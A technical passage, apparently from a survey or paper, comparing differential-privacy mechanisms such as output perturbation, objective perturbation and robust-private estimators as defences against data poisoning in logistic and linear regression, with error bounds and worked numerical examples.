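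A larger Λ reduces the noise but also shrinks the fit. By the earlier calculation, the clean fit in this example has length at most 0.031/Λ. For any Λ, the noise is therefore at least 40α/0.031 times as long as the fit, so it is longer than the fit once α exceeds 0.08%.

Objective perturbation has the same problem. At Λ = 0.01 and α = 1%, the correction for stretching uses half of ε, and the random term contributes a gradient of mean length 4dα = 0.8. This is 26 times the data's average gradient at θ = 0, so the noise largely determines the direction of the fit. Substituting ε = 1/(αn) into the noise term of the sample-size bound cancels n and leaves a limit on α. The excess loss g must be at least a constant times αdW log(d/β), and more data does not lower this minimum.

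The defender loses this accuracy only when privacy alone has to provide the certificate. At a fixed ε, the noise shrinks as n grows, and the poisoned model remains close to the clean one because the stability bound still applies. The extra noise gives a stronger guarantee that no event becomes more than e times as likely after poisoning.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise satisfies only the weaker (ε, δ) form of privacy, but its length grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of features, while the noise in ordinary output perturbation grows in proportion to d. This is because a Gaussian vector with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length of about σ√d, and the σ needed to hide a shift of a given length does not depend on d.

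Suppose again that the attacker can move the fit by up to 2 and that some harmful event has probability 5% on clean data. With the noise of mean length 40, poisoning can raise this probability to at most 13.6%. With Gaussian noise, the worst event is a half-space in the direction of the shift, and its probability rises from 5% to at most Φ(−1.645 + 2/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound is also 13.6% when σ ≈ 3.7, but the noise length is then only about 16. With 100 features, the same bound requires a length of 200 for the original noise and about 37 for Gaussian noise.

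The improvement therefore grows with dimension. But with 20 features, the noise is still about eight times as long as the shift it protects against, and more data does not reduce it either.

### Newer versions of objective perturbation

The privacy proof for objective perturbation assumes that the learner releases the exact minimiser, whereas real software stops after a finite number of steps. In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues introduced approximate minima perturbation to close this gap. Their method stops once the gradient is small enough and adds a little Gaussian noise to the result. As Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, describe it, the expected excess loss is of order

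W √(d log(1/δ))/(nε),

where W is the length of the best parameter vector, plus a term for stopping early that becomes negligible when the allowed gradient is of order 1/n². Substituting ε = 1/(αn) gives Wα√(d log(1/δ)), so in this bound, too, the number of examples cancels.

Redberg and colleagues (2023) used privacy profiles and Rényi differential privacy to tighten the privacy accounting for both versions. Their analysis also shows that logistic regression is a favourable case because each example affects the gradient only along its own feature vector. Without such structure, the privacy loss itself can depend on the dimension.

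Watkins and Arora remove the second addition of noise. They draw one Gaussian vector, add the linear term to the objective, run ordinary gradient descent from zero and release the last iterate. The original proof recovers the noise from the condition that the gradient is zero, which does not hold exactly after finitely many steps. They instead prove that, after enough steps, different noise vectors lead to different outputs, and that the map from noise to output is smooth enough for the same argument to work. They also show that one factor of (1 + 1/(4nΛ)) is enough, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues needed two.

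The starting point of gradient descent must not depend on the noise. Watkins and Arora construct an example with a linear loss in which gradient descent starts at a multiple of the noise vector. With a suitable step size, the noise in the starting point exactly cancels the noise in the objective, so the learner releases a fixed function of the data, which provides no privacy.

The worked example is a logistic regression with a million examples, 10,000 features and Λ = 0.01. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, 1,500 passes over the data are enough, or 519 under a more precise version of the theorem. With 99% probability over the sample, the expected regularised loss is at most 0.059 above its minimum. Noise accounts for only 0.0001 of this, and nearly all the rest is a bound on ordinary sampling error. These are proven limits rather than measured accuracies, but they show how little the noise can add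 to the loss when it has to hide one example in a million.

Hiding 1% of the examples requires far more noise. Replacing a share α of the data can change the average gradient by 2α, which is 0.02 for 1%. If σ equals this amount, the noise term in their bound rises from 0.0001 to 400, far above the zero vector's loss of 0.69.

The same bound allows a direct comparison with a learner that uses no noise. Watkins and Arora limit the average increase in the regularised training loss to dσ²/(2Λ), apart from a tiny term for stopping early. With σ = 2α, this is 2dα²/Λ. The penalty costs up to ΛW²/2 more, compared with a parameter vector of length W. The best choice of Λ makes the two costs equal, and their sum is then

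2αW√d.

If the learner adds no noise, the gradient of the clean objective at the poisoned fit has length at most 2α, so the attack leaves the clean objective at most (2α)²/(2Λ) = 2α²/Λ above its minimum. Adding the increase in loss from the penalty and choosing the best Λ gives a bound of 2αW. By these bounds, noise alone can increase the loss by √d times as much as an attack can for a learner without noise.

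In the example with 20 features, W is 6.7, and the true parameters have a loss of about 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the zero vector. For α up to 0.7%, the noise-free learner is guaranteed to do better than the zero vector after poisoning. The bound guarantees this for the private learner only for α up to 0.16%, even if nobody attacks.

Two high-dimensional analyses aim to predict the typical error instead of bounding the worst case. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) covers objective perturbation for logistic regression, but its convergence result for that case is weaker than its result for robust linear regression. In *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms*, Sakata and Tanzawa (2026) study linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. In their model, output noise always increases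 the prediction error, by the average squared effect of the noise on a prediction. They find that too much noise in objective perturbation can make the fit more sensitive to a single example. Their privacy measure averages over typical data sets, so it gives no certificate against a poisoner who picks the worst one.

### Learners built to be both robust and private

The methods so far start from an ordinary fit, which a few bad examples can move, and use noise to hide the movement. Asi and colleagues instead start from a robust estimator and sample θ according to a count of changed examples. Liu, Kong and Oh (2021) built a related method from robust statistics for means, covariances, linear regression and principal components, but gave no efficient algorithm. Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made this kind of sampling efficient for some problems by replacing the exact count with a score computable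 in polynomial time.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, apply this framework to the mean of a normal distribution and to linear regression with normal features. They measure the distance from the best estimate that a learner without privacy could compute from the same data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an exponential-time algorithm reaches a distance of

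(d + log(1/β))/(εn)

with probability at least 1 − β. Their polynomial-time algorithm adds a second term, (d + log(1/β))^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid such an extra cost in general.

These bounds add a term for the dimension to a term for the failure probability β, so a defender can certify robustness to poisoning with much less error than by setting ε = 1/(αn). The defender can keep ε = 1 and make β slightly smaller than e^(−αn), so that, by group privacy, the failure probability is still small after αn changes. The exponential-time bound then becomes about d/n + α, and the larger term of the polynomial-time bound becomes (d/n + α)^(3/4). With α = 1% and enough data to make d/n negligible, these are about 0.01 and 0.03, with no factor of d or √d. More data again reduces the error, because it shrinks the d/n term.

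None of these efficient results covers logistic regression. Asi and colleagues' general construction applies to any robust estimator, including one for logistic regression, but there is no known efficient way to compute the counts for it. The efficient algorithms for means and linear regression rely on sum-of-squares methods, which work with polynomial equations and inequalities. The equations for a least-squares fit are polynomial, but those for a logistic fit contain the function σ, which is not. Extending the approach to logistic regression would therefore need at least a good polynomial approximation of σ, or a different way to score the candidates.
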